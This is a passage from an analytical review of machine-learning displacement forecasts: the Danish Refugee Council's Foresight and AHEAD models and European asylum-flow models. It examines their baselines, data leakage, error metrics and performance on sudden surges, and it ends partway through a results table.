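In *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*, Nair, Madsen and Kjærum (2023) describe how they built the system. They started with interviews with thousands of people on the move, sorted the reasons for leaving into groups such as conflict, economic need and lack of rights, and looked for national statistics to measure each group. The first version used over 120 of these indicators, and the current one uses 148, from 18 open sources, covering the economy, security, governance, the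 environment and society. Some reasons have no matching statistic. For example, people often said they left because others were leaving, which Nair and colleagues could not easily turn into an input.

Foresight has a separate model for each horizon:

ŷ(t+h) = f_h(x(t)), for h = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here x(t) is the country's set of indicators in year t, and f_h is a model that the developers trained to estimate displacement h years later. The three-year forecast therefore doesn't use the one-year forecast, so an error in the first year doesn't carry over into the third.

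The models are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts past cases by simple tests, such as whether battle deaths exceeded some number, and gives each group its own estimate. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. Like random forests, boosted trees have trouble forecasting values far outside their training data. *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning* (Kjærum and Madsen, 2025) describes a later version that averages boosted trees with linear models. A linear model can forecast values outside that range, but only by assuming that the relationship in less extreme years still holds.

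Many of the indicators arrive late, some by several years. Foresight fills the gap with an autoregressive model, which projects each indicator from its own past values. This is reasonable for indicators that change slowly, such as school enrolment, but riskier for a country approaching war, because the projections tend to continue the pattern of the peaceful years. For gaps in the middle of a series, the system interpolates between the years on either side, which causes leakage if the modeller fills the gaps before splitting the data.

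The forecasts use no data from the year they cover. The Council issues preliminary forecasts early in the year and updates them after the official displacement figures come out around June, but even the updates use data only up to the previous December. The final 2022 forecast for Ukraine therefore did not account for the invasion that had begun in February. Foresight also uses data only from the country being forecast, so a neighbour's preparations to invade don't affect the forecast.

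Annual data are also scarce. The training data begin in 1995, so a country has at most 28 yearly values through 2022, far fewer than the 148 indicators. Some indicators will therefore match past displacement by chance, which is why tests on later years are important.

### The test in Afghanistan and Myanmar

Nair and colleagues report that "five-fold cross validation" gave a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 6.9% for Afghanistan and 8.1% for Myanmar one year ahead. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation would be a weak test of a forecast because it splits the data at random, which lets the model estimate a year's displacement partly from later years.

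The actual test seems to have been stricter. In the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020), the Council and IBM described it to outside reviewers as a rolling-origin test, with training data from 1995 onwards and forecasts for 2010 to 2015. They also gave the errors of a persistence forecast, so Foresight's skill can be calculated.

| | Foresight error | Persistence error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
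| Afghanistan, 1 year ahead | 6.9% | 7.0% | 1% |
| Afghanistan, 2 years ahead | 5.7% | 4.9% | −16% |
| Afghanistan, 3 years ahead | 7.6% | 8.0% | 5% |
| Myanmar, 1 year ahead | 8.1% | 15.1% | 46% |
| Myanmar, 2 years ahead | 15.8% | 19.0% | 17% |
| Myanmar, 3 years ahead | 20.0% | 22.2% | 10% |

For Afghanistan, Foresight did about as well as repeating the last known figure, and somewhat worse at two years. Its 6.9% error was low mostly because the Afghan total was stable. For Myanmar, Foresight reduced the error from repeating the last known figure by nearly half at one year, a strong result, but only by a little at three years.

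*DRC and IBM*, a promotional summary by the Danish Refugee Council and IBM, cites "a high degree of accuracy" in both countries. A persistence forecast would also have been highly accurate in Afghanistan.

The model did better in a longer test, from 2010 to 2019. Its average one-year error was 8% in Afghanistan and 10% in Myanmar, against 11.2% and 15.4% for persistence, which gives a skill of about 29% and 35%. The developers nonetheless called the Afghan result similar to persistence, perhaps because ten forecasts per country are too few to distinguish a small advantage from luck. Charts in the Danish Refugee Council's slide set *Displacement Forecasting and Impact of COVID-19* show individual errors of up to 30%, much larger than the averages.

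Both tests probably make the model look slightly more accurate than it is. Nair and colleagues tried several types of model and kept the one with the lowest error on years whose outcomes they already knew. If they also used those years for the published scores, information from the test data leaked into their choice of model.

### From 8% to 19%

Kjærum and Madsen's later, much broader evaluation reports a mean error of 19% and a median of 11% across 214 historical forecasts in 26 countries. Most of these forecasts cover 2015 to 2022, and a few go back to 2010. The majority must be hindcasts, since the system covered only two countries when it went into use in 2020.

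The earlier figures of 6.9% and 8.1% are means, so they should be compared with 19%. Cross-validation probably did not make them lower, because the Council used the same rolling design for the larger evaluation. The difference in countries and years is a more likely explanation. Afghanistan's total changed slowly in the early 2010s, whereas the 26 countries include several where displacement rose steeply after 2015. By the Council's count, the combined total for all 26 rose from 48 million in 2015 to 95 million in 2022. The developers may also have tuned the model to suit its first two countries, but they have published nothing that shows how much this mattered.

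A minority of large errors pulls the mean error above the median. The Council found that half of 188 forecasts were within 10% of the outcome and almost two thirds were within 15%. Since the mean error was 19%, the remaining third must have been wrong by more than 30% on average.

Even the mean hides the worst cases, because an underestimate can't have a percentage error above 100%. The forecast for Ukraine in 2022 was 93% too low, but it adds less than half a percentage point to an average over 214 forecasts. A system could miss several new wars completely and still have a mean error of about 20%.

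None of these evaluations held out a country, and none scored onsets separately. Kjærum and Madsen report that errors grow with the size of the increase in displacement, and that this pattern is stronger in Foresight than in the Council's later model for provinces. They give no figures for Foresight, so a planner can't tell whether its typical error in a surge is 30% or 80%.

The choice of countries also means that the 214 forecasts provide almost no evidence about false alarms. The Council selected countries with "ongoing and evolving displacement crises" after most of the test years had passed. This selection includes some countries where displacement had been low and then rose, which makes the test harder, but it leaves out countries that looked fragile and stayed calm.

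### Comparison with humanitarian response plans

Each year, the aid organisations working in a crisis write a joint humanitarian response plan, which often includes an estimate of how many displaced people they will have to help. Kjærum and Madsen checked 140 of these plans against what happened. About 70% of the plans underestimated displacement, and the average error was 22%.

They had a Foresight forecast for 123 of the plans:

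| | Response plans | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23% | 19% |
| Median error | 17% | 12% |

Foresight's mean error was about 17% lower than the planners', and its median error was about 29% lower. This comparison is the most relevant one for an agency deciding whether to use the system, since the agency would otherwise rely on the plan. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz wanted to make a similar comparison for Somalia but couldn't.

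An earlier, smaller comparison had a similar result. Nair and colleagues looked at plans for 20 countries, found numerical estimates in 13 and reported that Foresight was more accurate in nine of those. If the two methods were equally good, Foresight would still do at least this well about 13% of the time. The 123 plans are better evidence, although Kjærum and Madsen give no margin of error for the difference.

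There are two reasons to be careful with the result. The people who wrote a plan for 2016 had only the data available at the time, while a hindcast for 2016 comes from a model that the Council designed years later and probably uses revised statistics. The plans also give the number of displaced people within a country, whereas Foresight's total includes those who have fled abroad, so the two percentages may not refer to the same people.

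It is also unclear to what extent the planners were forecasting. Kjærum and Madsen found no consistent practice behind the plan figures, which are only "sometimes based on a scenario or expectations of future developments". A plan that copies the latest count is a persistence forecast, which is too low whenever displacement rises. Because the total doubled during the period, this alone could explain much of the planners' tendency to underestimate.

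### The missing persistence comparison

Foresight beat the plans, but that does not show that it also beats persistence, which repeats last year's figure. Nair and colleagues themselves describe persistence as "very competitive" in long crises such as Afghanistan's, and long crises make up much of the Council's list. If persistence would also have beaten the plans, agencies could get the same improvement without machine learning.

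The developers seem to have published a comparison with a persistence forecast only for Afghanistan and Myanmar. The 2023 report has none for the 26 countries, and Kjærum and Madsen's article has one for the provincial model but not for Foresight. The Danish Refugee Council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023), the page where planners can download the numbers, repeats the 19% average without a baseline.

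The published totals give only a rough idea of what the missing comparison might show. Growth from 48 million to 95 million in seven years is about 10% a year, so a persistence forecast of the combined total would have been about 9% too low in a typical year. Persistence's average error for individual countries was probably larger, because rises in some countries offset falls in others in the combined total. That error could have been 15%, which would give Foresight negative skill, or 30%, which would give it good skill. A trend forecast is also worth including because it would have captured some of the steady growth that persistence misses.

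This comparison would take little work, because it needs only the official figures that the Council already uses to score Foresight and the starting estimates that were available when it issued each forecast.

### Low forecasts and the Rohingya flight of 2017

About 60% of Foresight's forecasts were too low. This bias is smaller than the planners', but with over 200 forecasts it is unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it is to be expected from any method that learns from the past while displacement is growing rapidly. Another part may arise because the developers judged models by MAPE, which favours forecasts that are too low.

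The system's clearest failure on a past surge was its forecast for Myanmar in 2017, when the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled the country. Nair and colleagues ran the system retrospectively and found that it would have missed the crisis, in which close to a million people fled their homes. Myanmar already had a long record of displacement, including earlier flights of Rohingya to Bangladesh, so this was a surge rather than an onset. It should have been easier to forecast than a war in a country with no such record.

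National averages were probably a large part of the problem. The Council and IBM had warned in the model card that Foresight does less well where displacement is confined to one area, and gave Myanmar as the example. Persecution of one group in one state may hardly change a country's statistics on employment, governance or even violence. The timing also made the exodus harder to forecast, because it began in late August and a forecast for 2017 would have used data only up to the end of 2016.

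Myanmar's average scores barely reflect that the system missed one of the largest refugee movements of the decade. The average one-year error is 8.1% in the test for 2010–2015, which stops before the crisis, and 10% in the test for 2010–2019, which includes it. If the forecasts for the first six years were the same in both tests, the average error for 2016–2019 was only about 13%.

Human planners also missed the exodus. Kjærum and Madsen cite an evaluation of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which found that its March 2017 strategy contained no plans for a new influx. About three weeks before the exodus, UNHCR rated its Bangladesh operation at medium risk of an emergency. It had little emergency stock there and a small team looking after 34,000 registered refugees. The model's failure is therefore not evidence that people would have done better. But the evaluators of UNICEF's response also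 judged that the history of the Rohingya made more arrivals predictable, which suggests that there were useful warning signs that neither the planners nor the model used.

### What happens when the inputs change

Foresight lets analysts ask what would happen if, say, conflict rose by 5% or the economy shrank by 2%. Nair and colleagues tried to answer such questions by changing those inputs and rerunning the model, but found that the boosted trees were "not robust under these perturbations" because the training data were too sparse.

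The developers replaced that step with a simpler one. For each theme, they fitted a linear regression to a few indicators and used it to estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in displacement associated with a 1% change in the theme. The system then applies this percentage directly to the original forecast. For Afghanistan and Myanmar, some elasticities were not statistically significant, so the developers used estimates from a group of 25 countries with a history of displacement.

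This fix is reasonable for small changes, but it can't represent a new war. If the elasticity for conflict is 0.5 and a country's forecast is 100,000 displaced people, doubling the level of conflict raises the scenario by 50%, to 150,000. Even a tenfold increase gives only 550,000. An invasion could displace millions, and adding a percentage to a small starting number will rarely produce a figure that large.

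The problem that led to the repair may also affect forecasts when a war breaks out, because an outbreak changes the conflict indicators suddenly and by a large amount. If the main model gave unreliable answers when analysts changed its inputs by hand, there is little reason to trust its response when a war changes them. *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model*, the Centre for Humanitarian Data's summary of an outside review in 2020, also concluded that the system could not capture sudden-onset displacement.

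### Ranges that nobody has tested

A wide range around each forecast could at least show planners that a much worse outcome was possible. The developers first used the spread of the model's past errors to create a 95% interval. Nair and colleagues later found that these errors differed greatly between countries, so they trained separate models to estimate the 25th and 75th percentiles. The range between those percentiles should contain the outcome half the time. However, the Council's 2023 report still describes the first method.

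Nair and colleagues had too little data to evaluate the quality of the ranges, which is understandable for a pilot in two countries with about ten forecasts each. With 214 forecasts, a rough check of calibration is possible. About 107 outcomes should fall inside the 50% ranges, and if only 60 did, the ranges would clearly be too narrow. The check would be of little use for judging the ranges for any single country, and ranges that are well calibrated overall could still fail whenever a war starts. A 50% range is also of limited use for preparing for disasters, because a quarter of outcomes should lie above it and it doesn't show how far above.

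### The developers' case for using it

The developers acknowledge most of these weaknesses but argue that the system is still useful, mainly because of how agencies plan. In its annual planning, the Council brings experts together to discuss how a crisis is likely to develop, how many people may have to flee and what resources it will need. Foresight gives them a starting number and a set of possible causes to debate. By 2023, Foresight had informed planning in seven country operations and had about 100 users a month inside and outside the Council.

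Nair and colleagues see the model as a way to combine local knowledge with more data than any one expert could follow, not as a replacement for this discussion. They value the scenarios for the same reason. In *The Future of Displacement*, Novack, Madsen and Kjærum add that peacebuilders and aid workers can use the scenarios to think through the effects of a policy before adopting it. This works only if the elasticities reflect causes, and a regression on sparse historical data can't establish that they do.

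Kbah and Gralla studied Foresight from the outside in *Understanding Enablers and Barriers for Deploying AI/ML in Humanitarian Organizations* (2023). They concluded that presenting it as a supplement to human judgment was critical to its adoption, and that its inability to predict unprecedented events was a major barrier to wider use. They relied mostly on public documents from the organisations that built the system, so the study is better evidence of how the developers presented Foresight than of whether it improved any decisions.

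The case for using Foresight's forecasts is fairly good in crises already under way. An agency planning for next year in a country with five million displaced people needs a reasonable total more than a warning that a crisis exists, and Foresight's totals have been somewhat closer to the actual figures than those in the response plans. The forecasts are also known to tend to be low, so planners can allow for that when they set budgets.

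Kjærum and Madsen distinguish "black swans", improbable events with severe consequences, from "grey rhinos", visible but neglected dangers, and say that their work has found new ways to address grey rhinos. The Rohingya flight is an awkward case for this claim, because if the evaluators were right that more arrivals were predictable, Foresight missed a grey rhino.

To improve forecasts of surges, Kjærum and Madsen suggest training a model only on past surges, or training one to predict whether displacement will rise by more than a threshold such as 500,000 people. The second approach would at least reward a model for detecting the events that matter most. Both approaches would have few examples to learn from, since even 26 countries over 28 years give only 728 country-years, and rises of that size make up a small fraction. A model trained only on surges might estimate how large a surge will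 be, but it could not learn when one is coming because it would have no quiet years for comparison.

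## Forecasts for provinces in Burkina Faso

The Danish Refugee Council began using Foresight, its national model, in 2020. That year it also started work on AHEAD (Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement), which forecasts displacement in individual provinces and districts three to four months ahead. The Council built AHEAD for the Liptako-Gourma region of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, but the published accuracy figures all come from Burkina Faso. Kjærum and Madsen compare those figures with two simple baselines, which makes this test more informative than the one for Foresight.

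### How AHEAD works

AHEAD estimates the stock of internally displaced people (IDPs) in each area, month by month:

D(s,t) = D(s,t−1) + βx(t) + ε(t)

Here D(s,t) is the number of IDPs in area s in month t, x(t) is a set of conditions in that area and its neighbours, β is the weight on each condition, and ε(t) is random error. If the conditions had no effect, the forecast would be last month's number of IDPs. AHEAD therefore starts from this persistence forecast and predicts the change.

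The conditions include violent events, kidnappings and looting, attacks by extremist groups, and civilian deaths. Kjærum and Madsen also use food prices, the share of people in a food crisis, vegetation health, child mortality, and a survey index of how safe people feel. Child mortality may help show which provinces are vulnerable, but it changes too slowly to show when people will flee.

A forecast made in June for October also needs an estimate of conditions from July to October, and Kjærum and Madsen don't explain where AHEAD gets it. If the hindcasts used records of the actual violence in those months, that would be leakage, and the published errors would be too low.

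Displacement counts in the region come out at irregular intervals, so AHEAD estimates the missing monthly counts together with its weights. If a province had 10,000 IDPs in January and 16,000 in April, with no counts in between, and most of the violence came in March, the model would place most of the increase in March. This method doesn't leak later information into the forecast as long as every count it uses dates from before the forecast.

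Repeated figures are a harder problem. Kjærum and Madsen found far more unchanged figures than they expected and suspect that officials often re-entered the old number without a new count. A model trained on these figures as if they were all accurate would learn that attacks often displace nobody. AHEAD is therefore a hurdle model, in which one part generally estimates whether the figure changes and another estimates by how much.

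UNHCR's *Operational Update January-March 2026* (2026) still gives Burkina Faso's national total as 2,062,534 IDPs, the government's count from March 2023. A persistence forecast, which repeats the last known figure, would therefore have matched the official total exactly for three years. Yet the *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026*, from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), cites government reports of over a million returns by July 2025 and more than 167,000 newly displaced people in the first seven months of that year.

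### One set of weights for every place and date

Kjærum and Madsen assume that the relationship between conditions and displacement is constant in time and space. The advantage is that a province with no history of displacement gets a forecast based on what happened in other provinces when violence rose, whereas a persistence forecast would stay at zero. Separate weights for each province would also be very unreliable, because there are so few counts per province.

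The assumption is less likely to hold in a new conflict because the same kind of recorded event can have very different effects. Suppose the model learned from raids on villages that each violent event displaces about 100 people. If an army then shells a city, ten recorded events would add only 1,000 people to the forecast, even if half the city leaves. Armed groups can also trap people by blocking the roads, so fewer people may flee as violence increases. The weights can adapt as new counts arrive, but they would do so slowly because the model also has to fit all the earlier months.

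AHEAD also assumes that most people flee within their own area or to a neighbouring one. This assumption is sensible for local raids but less so for a war in which people flee to the capital.

### The hindcasts

The modellers ran a rolling-origin test in which they forecast the number of displaced people in each of Burkina Faso's 45 provinces four months ahead from seven past dates, giving 315 hindcasts.

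| | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|
| AHEAD | 15% |
| Persistence | 21% |
| Trend over the previous 24 months | 21% |

AHEAD's skill over both baselines is about 29%, or between 24% and 33% allowing for rounding. Its forecasts were too low 52% of the time, compared with 60% for Foresight.

However, the sample provides few independent tests, because it covers only seven dates and the provinces share the same war, so the 45 forecasts for the same four months tend to be right or wrong together. A stronger baseline might also narrow the lead. A 24-month trend reacts slowly when displacement speeds up, so a trend based on the last six months could do better. The average of the two baselines could also do better, since persistence is too low whenever displacement rises and a trend forecast is too high whenever growth slows.

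The Bayesian method behind AHEAD produces a range of possible outcomes as well as a single number, but Kjærum and Madsen do not report checking whether the range is well calibrated.

### Errors in the largest increases

Kjærum and Madsen acknowledge that AHEAD has difficulty predicting the onset of displacement and unprecedented escalation. They note that the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Assessing the technical feasibility of conflict prediction for anticipatory action* found similar problems in models that predict conflict.

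AHEAD's error tended to rise with the relative change in displacement, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation would be close to 1 for a persistence forecast, which assumes no change and is therefore wrong by the amount of the change.

In the quarter of cases with the largest relative increases, all above 35.4% over three months, AHEAD's average error was 34%. The most important gap in the evaluation is that Kjærum and Madsen did not publish the baselines' errors for these cases, so readers cannot tell whether AHEAD was more accurate than the baselines.

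The other figures give a rough estimate of persistence's error. After a rise of 35.4%, a persistence forecast is 26% below the new total, so its average error in this quarter must have been above 26%. If every stock had risen by 52%, persistence would have had an error of 34%, the same as AHEAD's, and AHEAD would have had no skill. If every stock had doubled, persistence would have had an error of 50%.

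The overall averages narrow this down a little. If the changes in the other three quarters of cases were spread evenly between zero and 35.4%, persistence's average error in those cases would be about 14%. Its overall average error is 21%, so its error in the largest increases would have to be about 41%. AHEAD's skill would then be about 17% in the largest increases and 40% elsewhere. The even spread is a guess, and the calculation ignores falls in displacement. If many counts did not change at all, persistence would have done better in the other cases and worse in the largest increases, so AHEAD's skill in those increases would be higher. The Council has released its data and code, so anyone could replace this guess with the real figures.

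AHEAD's average error was lower, at 21%, in the quarter of cases where the number of displaced people rose most, by more than 4,759 in each case. But these increases may have been small compared with the number of people already displaced. If a province's displaced population rises from 50,000 to 60,000, an error of 21% is 12,600 people, which is more than the increase.

Some provinces may have had few IDPs before a large relative increase, and these cases would resemble onsets. Kjærum and Madsen didn't score them separately, and they never removed a province from the training data before forecasting its displacement.

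### Whether the forecasts lead to the right decision

The Council wants to use AHEAD's forecasts as triggers, meaning that an agency would release money or start an action when a forecast reaches a value fixed in advance. Kjærum and Madsen checked what would have happened if the Council had acted whenever AHEAD forecast an increase of more than 1,200 people.

| | Displacement rose by more than 1,200 | It did not |
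|---|---|---|
| AHEAD's forecast called for action | 102 | 44 |
| AHEAD's forecast did not | 53 | 116 |

The decision would have been correct in 218 of 315 cases, or 69%. In 17% of cases the agency would have missed an increase, and in 14% it would have acted unnecessarily.

An agency that never acted would have been right in the 160 cases (51%) where displacement did not rise by 1,200, and wrong in the other 155. Using AHEAD's forecasts would have reduced the number of wrong decisions to 97. AHEAD predicted 66% of the increases, and 70% of its warnings were correct.

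A persistence forecast never shows an increase, so relying on it would mean never acting. The trend forecast would be a harder test, because it would also have led to action in a province where displacement had grown by 500 people a month for two years. Kjærum and Madsen don't report how many decisions the trend forecast would have got right.

Large increases in displacement were also common in Burkina Faso, with rises of more than 1,200 people in nearly half the cases. The trigger therefore mostly had to separate provinces with more displacement from those with less, which is a different task from finding the one province where displacement is about to start.

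With the trigger at 10,000 people, the agency would have acted 12% of the time and 90% of its decisions would have been correct. This sounds much better than 69%, but large increases are rarer, so never acting would also be right more often. Kjærum and Madsen don't give the number of increases above 10,000. The two published percentages are consistent with any share from 2% to 22% of cases, including these:

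| Warnings that were correct | Cases with an increase above 10,000 | Correct decisions if the agency never acts | Increases that AHEAD caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 6% | 94% | 67% |
| One in two | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Three in four | 16% | 84% | 56% |

In the top row, never acting is right more often than AHEAD, but it misses every large increase, while AHEAD catches two-thirds of them. An agency might well still prefer AHEAD, depending on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed surge, so it can't choose between them on the 90% figure alone.

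### Warning signs from communities

Kjærum and Madsen propose combining the model with reports from people who live in the area, rather than relying on the model alone. These reports might cover whether people feel safe fetching water or whether their children can get to school. An agency would take cheap and harmless steps, such as assessing needs, on the forecast alone. It would move supplies or warn the public only if the local reports supported the forecast. A false warning may lead people to sell their belongings or flee needlessly, and one side in a conflict might use a forecast as a reason to attack first.

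This arrangement makes AHEAD's false alarms easier to accept, because an agency can afford to send a few staff to assess needs even when 30% of warnings are wrong.

Kjærum and Madsen tested the community signs using interviews from Project 21, a monitoring system that covers the Sahel. They had 246 cases, each based on at least 30 interviews in one area over four weeks. The rule was to act when 40% of people or fewer felt able to move around freely. In 81% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the following month's violence would be in the highest quarter.

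By definition, only about a quarter of cases fall in the highest quarter, so never acting would have been right about 75% of the time, about six percentage points less often than the rule. People may also feel unsafe because fighting has already started, so the rule needs to be compared with a forecast that next month's violence will match this month's. The rule was also tested on violence rather than displacement. Kjærum and Madsen could not test whether adding the interviews to AHEAD improves decisions, because the displacement and interview data overlapped too little.

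Local signs could still be useful in a new conflict, because a villager who sees fighters gathering can recognise danger without years of displacement data. But local knowledge also comes from experience, so people facing their first war may not know which signs matter. In an article that staff of the Council and two other organisations wrote for the Anticipation Hub, one informant in Burkina Faso said, "These communities have lived in these cycles of violence for so long."

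How an agency combines the two sources also affects which crises it catches. Suppose AHEAD detects 66% of surges, local signs detect 70%, and their misses are unrelated. An agency that waits for both will act in only 46% of surges, while one that acts on either will act in 90% but respond to more false alarms. AHEAD is weakest at onsets, so it seems better for an agency to respond to strong local signs of an onset without waiting for the model.

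### The pilot in Akobo

The Council tried its approach in Akobo, a county in eastern South Sudan on the Ethiopian border. Fighting there between the Lou Nuer and the Murle, two ethnic groups, tends to escalate through cattle raids, abductions and revenge killings. With local peace committees, the Council planned a response in three stages:

1. If AHEAD forecast an increase of 1,000 displaced people, the Council would mobilise staff, assess needs and identify the people most likely to need help.
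2. If people on the edge of town felt unsafe or began moving into the centre, the peace committees would start talks between the communities.
3. If the talks failed, raids and killings increased and young people mobilised to fight, the Council would step up the talks, warn communities and bring in relief supplies.

The forecast came first in this plan, so a surge that AHEAD missed would not have started the formal response.

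The Danish Refugee Council's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan* (2025) reports that the trigger was reached in mid-May 2024, when the model forecast that 1,500 people would flee over three months. Local reports supported the forecast. They described more violence, restrictions on movement and armed groups recruiting children, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)*. The Council responded by paying for talks between the communities.

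ACLED's *Helping the Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement*, a promotional page from the organisation that supplies AHEAD's conflict data, credits the response with preventing 2,800 displacements and saving €6.60 for every euro spent. The figure of 2,800 is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 1,500, although the two may cover different periods or areas. If savings are proportional to the number of displacements prevented, the pilot would have paid for itself by preventing about 420, so it may have been worthwhile even if 2,800 is much too high.

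It is difficult to know whether the talks prevented any displacement. If few people fled afterwards, either the talks worked or the forecast was wrong, and a single activation isn't enough to tell which. In *Lessons learned*, Easton-Calabria (2024) evaluated the pilots in South Sudan and Burkina Faso through qualitative research, which can show how a response worked but not how many people would otherwise have fled. A better test would compare several places where the model gave a warning, with the Council acting in only some of them, although withholding help would raise ethical problems.

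The UN's World Food Programme reports that the Burkina Faso pilot cut the average response time from 80 days to 40. Some of that gain may come from having a plan ready, which would help even with a poor forecast.

### A different war in the same county

Akobo later became a flashpoint in a much larger conflict. *As South Sudan Plans for Elections, a Town Counts the Cost* (Huon, 2026) describes how renewed fighting between government and opposition forces brought down the country's peace agreement. On 6 March 2026 the army gave people in Akobo 72 hours to leave before a planned operation. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Escalating Crisis in Akobo County* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate that more than 200,000 people fled between 7 and 9 March. Xinhua's *Conflict, displacement put thousands at risk in South Sudan* (2026) cites a later UNHCR figure of around 140,000 people displaced in the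 county, 140 times the pilot's trigger.

The Council apparently did not publish an AHEAD forecast for Akobo for those months, so it would be unfair to count this as a miss. Fighting in the surrounding state had displaced people since December 2025, and the model might have given some warning. But Kjærum and Madsen do not list an evacuation order among their conditions, and weights that AHEAD learned from cattle raids would be poorly suited to forecasting the effects of an army offensive. Talks between neighbouring communities could not have stopped the offensive either. About 100,000 people also crossed into Ethiopia, and a forecast of IDPs does not include them.

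The Council is now extending AHEAD to seven countries, including Ethiopia, Myanmar and Yemen, and WFP is testing the model in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Sudan. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Danish Refugee Council* (2026) announces a grant to expand the approach to Nigeria and Colombia. These countries have long histories of conflict, so forecasts there would not test AHEAD at the start of a war. But if the Council trained a version only on other countries and published its forecasts before adding local displacement data, they could still show whether AHEAD's weights work outside the places it was trained on.

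## Asylum applications and border crossings in Europe

EU member states send weekly counts of asylum applications by nationality to the EU's asylum agency, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes monthly counts that go back to 2008. Forecasters therefore have much more regular data than the Danish Refugee Council had for Burkina Faso, and can test models on hundreds of flows between countries, including several large, abrupt changes. But applications are a narrow measure of displacement, because a person who flees Afghanistan is counted only after reaching Europe and applying, which may take months.

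### A separate model for each pair of countries

*Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2022) describes a system that forecasts asylum applications up to four weeks ahead, covering people from about 200 countries who apply in any of 30 European countries. The researchers fit a separate model to each pair of countries, such as Syria and Germany, because the reasons for moving differ between pairs and change over time. They refit each model every week to the previous 12 months of data.

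Besides past applications, the models use:

- events in countries of origin and transit, from a database of world news called GDELT, with more weight on events that seem more likely to make people leave
- Google searches in the country of origin on 17 topics, such as passports, refugees and Germany
- detections of irregular crossings at the EU's external borders
- recognition rates, the share of asylum decisions that grant protection

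Each forecast takes four steps:

1. The system tests every series for change points, which are dates when its average or its variability shifted by more than chance would explain. It also raises an alert if the average of the last six weeks is more than 1.1 times the average of the last 24.
2. It finds the time lag at which each input is most closely correlated with applications.
3. It fits an elastic net, a linear regression that keeps only the more useful inputs.
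4. It forecasts the inputs themselves for the coming weeks and puts those values into the regression.

The elastic net chooses the weights β that minimise

(1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − β₀ − βxᵢ)² + λ × [ ½(1 − α) Σ βⱼ² + α Σ |βⱼ| ]

The first part is the average squared error over N weeks. The second part penalizes large weights. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, here 0.5, divides it between two types. The |βⱼ| term pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. A penalty of this kind is essential because a year of weekly data gives only 52 observations and there may be hundreds of inputs.

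The inputs that the model selected for Syrians in Germany changed markedly in the summer of 2018. Searches about Germany, Lebanon and passports replaced the recognition rate in Greece and searches about Egypt among the best predictors. Carammia and colleagues interpret this as a real change in migration patterns. Some of the shift may be chance, because with so many inputs and so few weeks of data, different inputs would fit best at different times even if migration patterns had stayed the same.

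### The weekly test

Carammia and colleagues ran a rolling-origin test, with a new hindcast every week from 30 April 2017 to 1 September 2019. Their baseline was ARIMA(1,0,1), a standard time-series model that uses only past applications:

y(t) = c + φy(t−1) + θε(t−1) + ε(t)

Here ε is the random error, and c, φ and θ are constants fitted to the data. The model's forecasts start near the latest value and drift back towards a long-run average.

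For Syrians in Germany, the largest flow for most of the period from 2014 to 2019, the average error was 7% and the median error 4%, compared with 15.2% and 14.7% for ARIMA.

These low averages probably don't measure the typical size of an error. An earlier version of the paper, Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin (2020), lists average errors for 70 flows, and some of them are negative. For Iraqis in Germany, the average error is 1.5%, but −6 when counted in applications. This is possible only if overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. A model that was 40% too high one week and 40% too low the next would have an average error of zero. The 7% therefore shows that the model had little bias, but not how far off it was in a typical week.

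The 2020 version also rates 43 of the flows, leaving out the EU totals and the very small flows. It rates 30 as "very good", meaning an average error below 10% or below 10 applications, and nine as "poor" or "very poor". The elastic net did better than ARIMA for all but four flows. The ratings use the same averages, so some "very good" flows may have had large errors in both directions that cancelled out.

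Carammia and colleagues don't report how accurate a persistence forecast would have been. Their example is a forecast of applications by Afghans across Europe in the four weeks after 30 December 2018. The elastic net forecast 3,445 applications and ARIMA forecast 2,826; the actual number was 3,424. Asylum offices close over Christmas, so ARIMA started from an unusually low figure, and it had no information about holidays to correct for this. An average of the weeks before Christmas might have done nearly as well as the elastic net.

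Possible leakage of later data into the hindcasts is a smaller problem. Carammia and colleagues say that each hindcast used only information available at the time. But they converted monthly border and recognition data to weekly values by linear interpolation, which lets later figures into a hindcast unless they redid the interpolation for each one. Outsiders can't easily check this because the weekly application data are not public.

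The test also shows little about new conflicts. By default, the system drops any series of applications whose recent peak is below 100, and three of the 70 pairs had too few applications for any forecast. A country that has sent almost no asylum-seekers to Europe therefore has no model until people start arriving.

Boss, Groeger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Bilateral Refugee Flows with High-dimensional Data and Machine Learning Techniques*, add that the test period was unusually calm. Applications for many country pairs fluctuated around a stable average, which suits a model like ARIMA. The test leaves out the surge of 2015 and 2016, so it can't show whether ARIMA or machine learning would do better in a surge.

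### Monthly forecasts through the surge of 2015

Boss and colleagues designed their test to include the surge. They forecast monthly asylum applications in each of the 27 EU countries one, three, six and twelve months ahead. The detailed results below come from the 2023 working paper, which covers 150 countries of origin. The published version, Boss, Groeger and colleagues (2024), *Forecasting bilateral asylum seeker flows with high-dimensional data and machine learning techniques*, covers 157.

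They used hundreds of economic, agricultural, political and conflict series. They also collected data on 192 Google search terms in ten languages, alone and combined with a destination's name, as in "visa Germany". Their best method averages the forecasts of a random forest and XGBoost, a type of gradient-boosted trees.

They also ran a rolling-origin test for each pair of countries, training the models on the latest 50 months of data each time. The data run from January 2008 to April 2021, so the hindcasts cover the surge of 2015 and the start of the pandemic.

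Boss and colleagues compare the model only with a persistence baseline. They divide the model's root mean squared error by the baseline's, so skill is 1 minus that ratio. The table shows results for a version of the model that also uses past applications as an input.

| Pairs of countries | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
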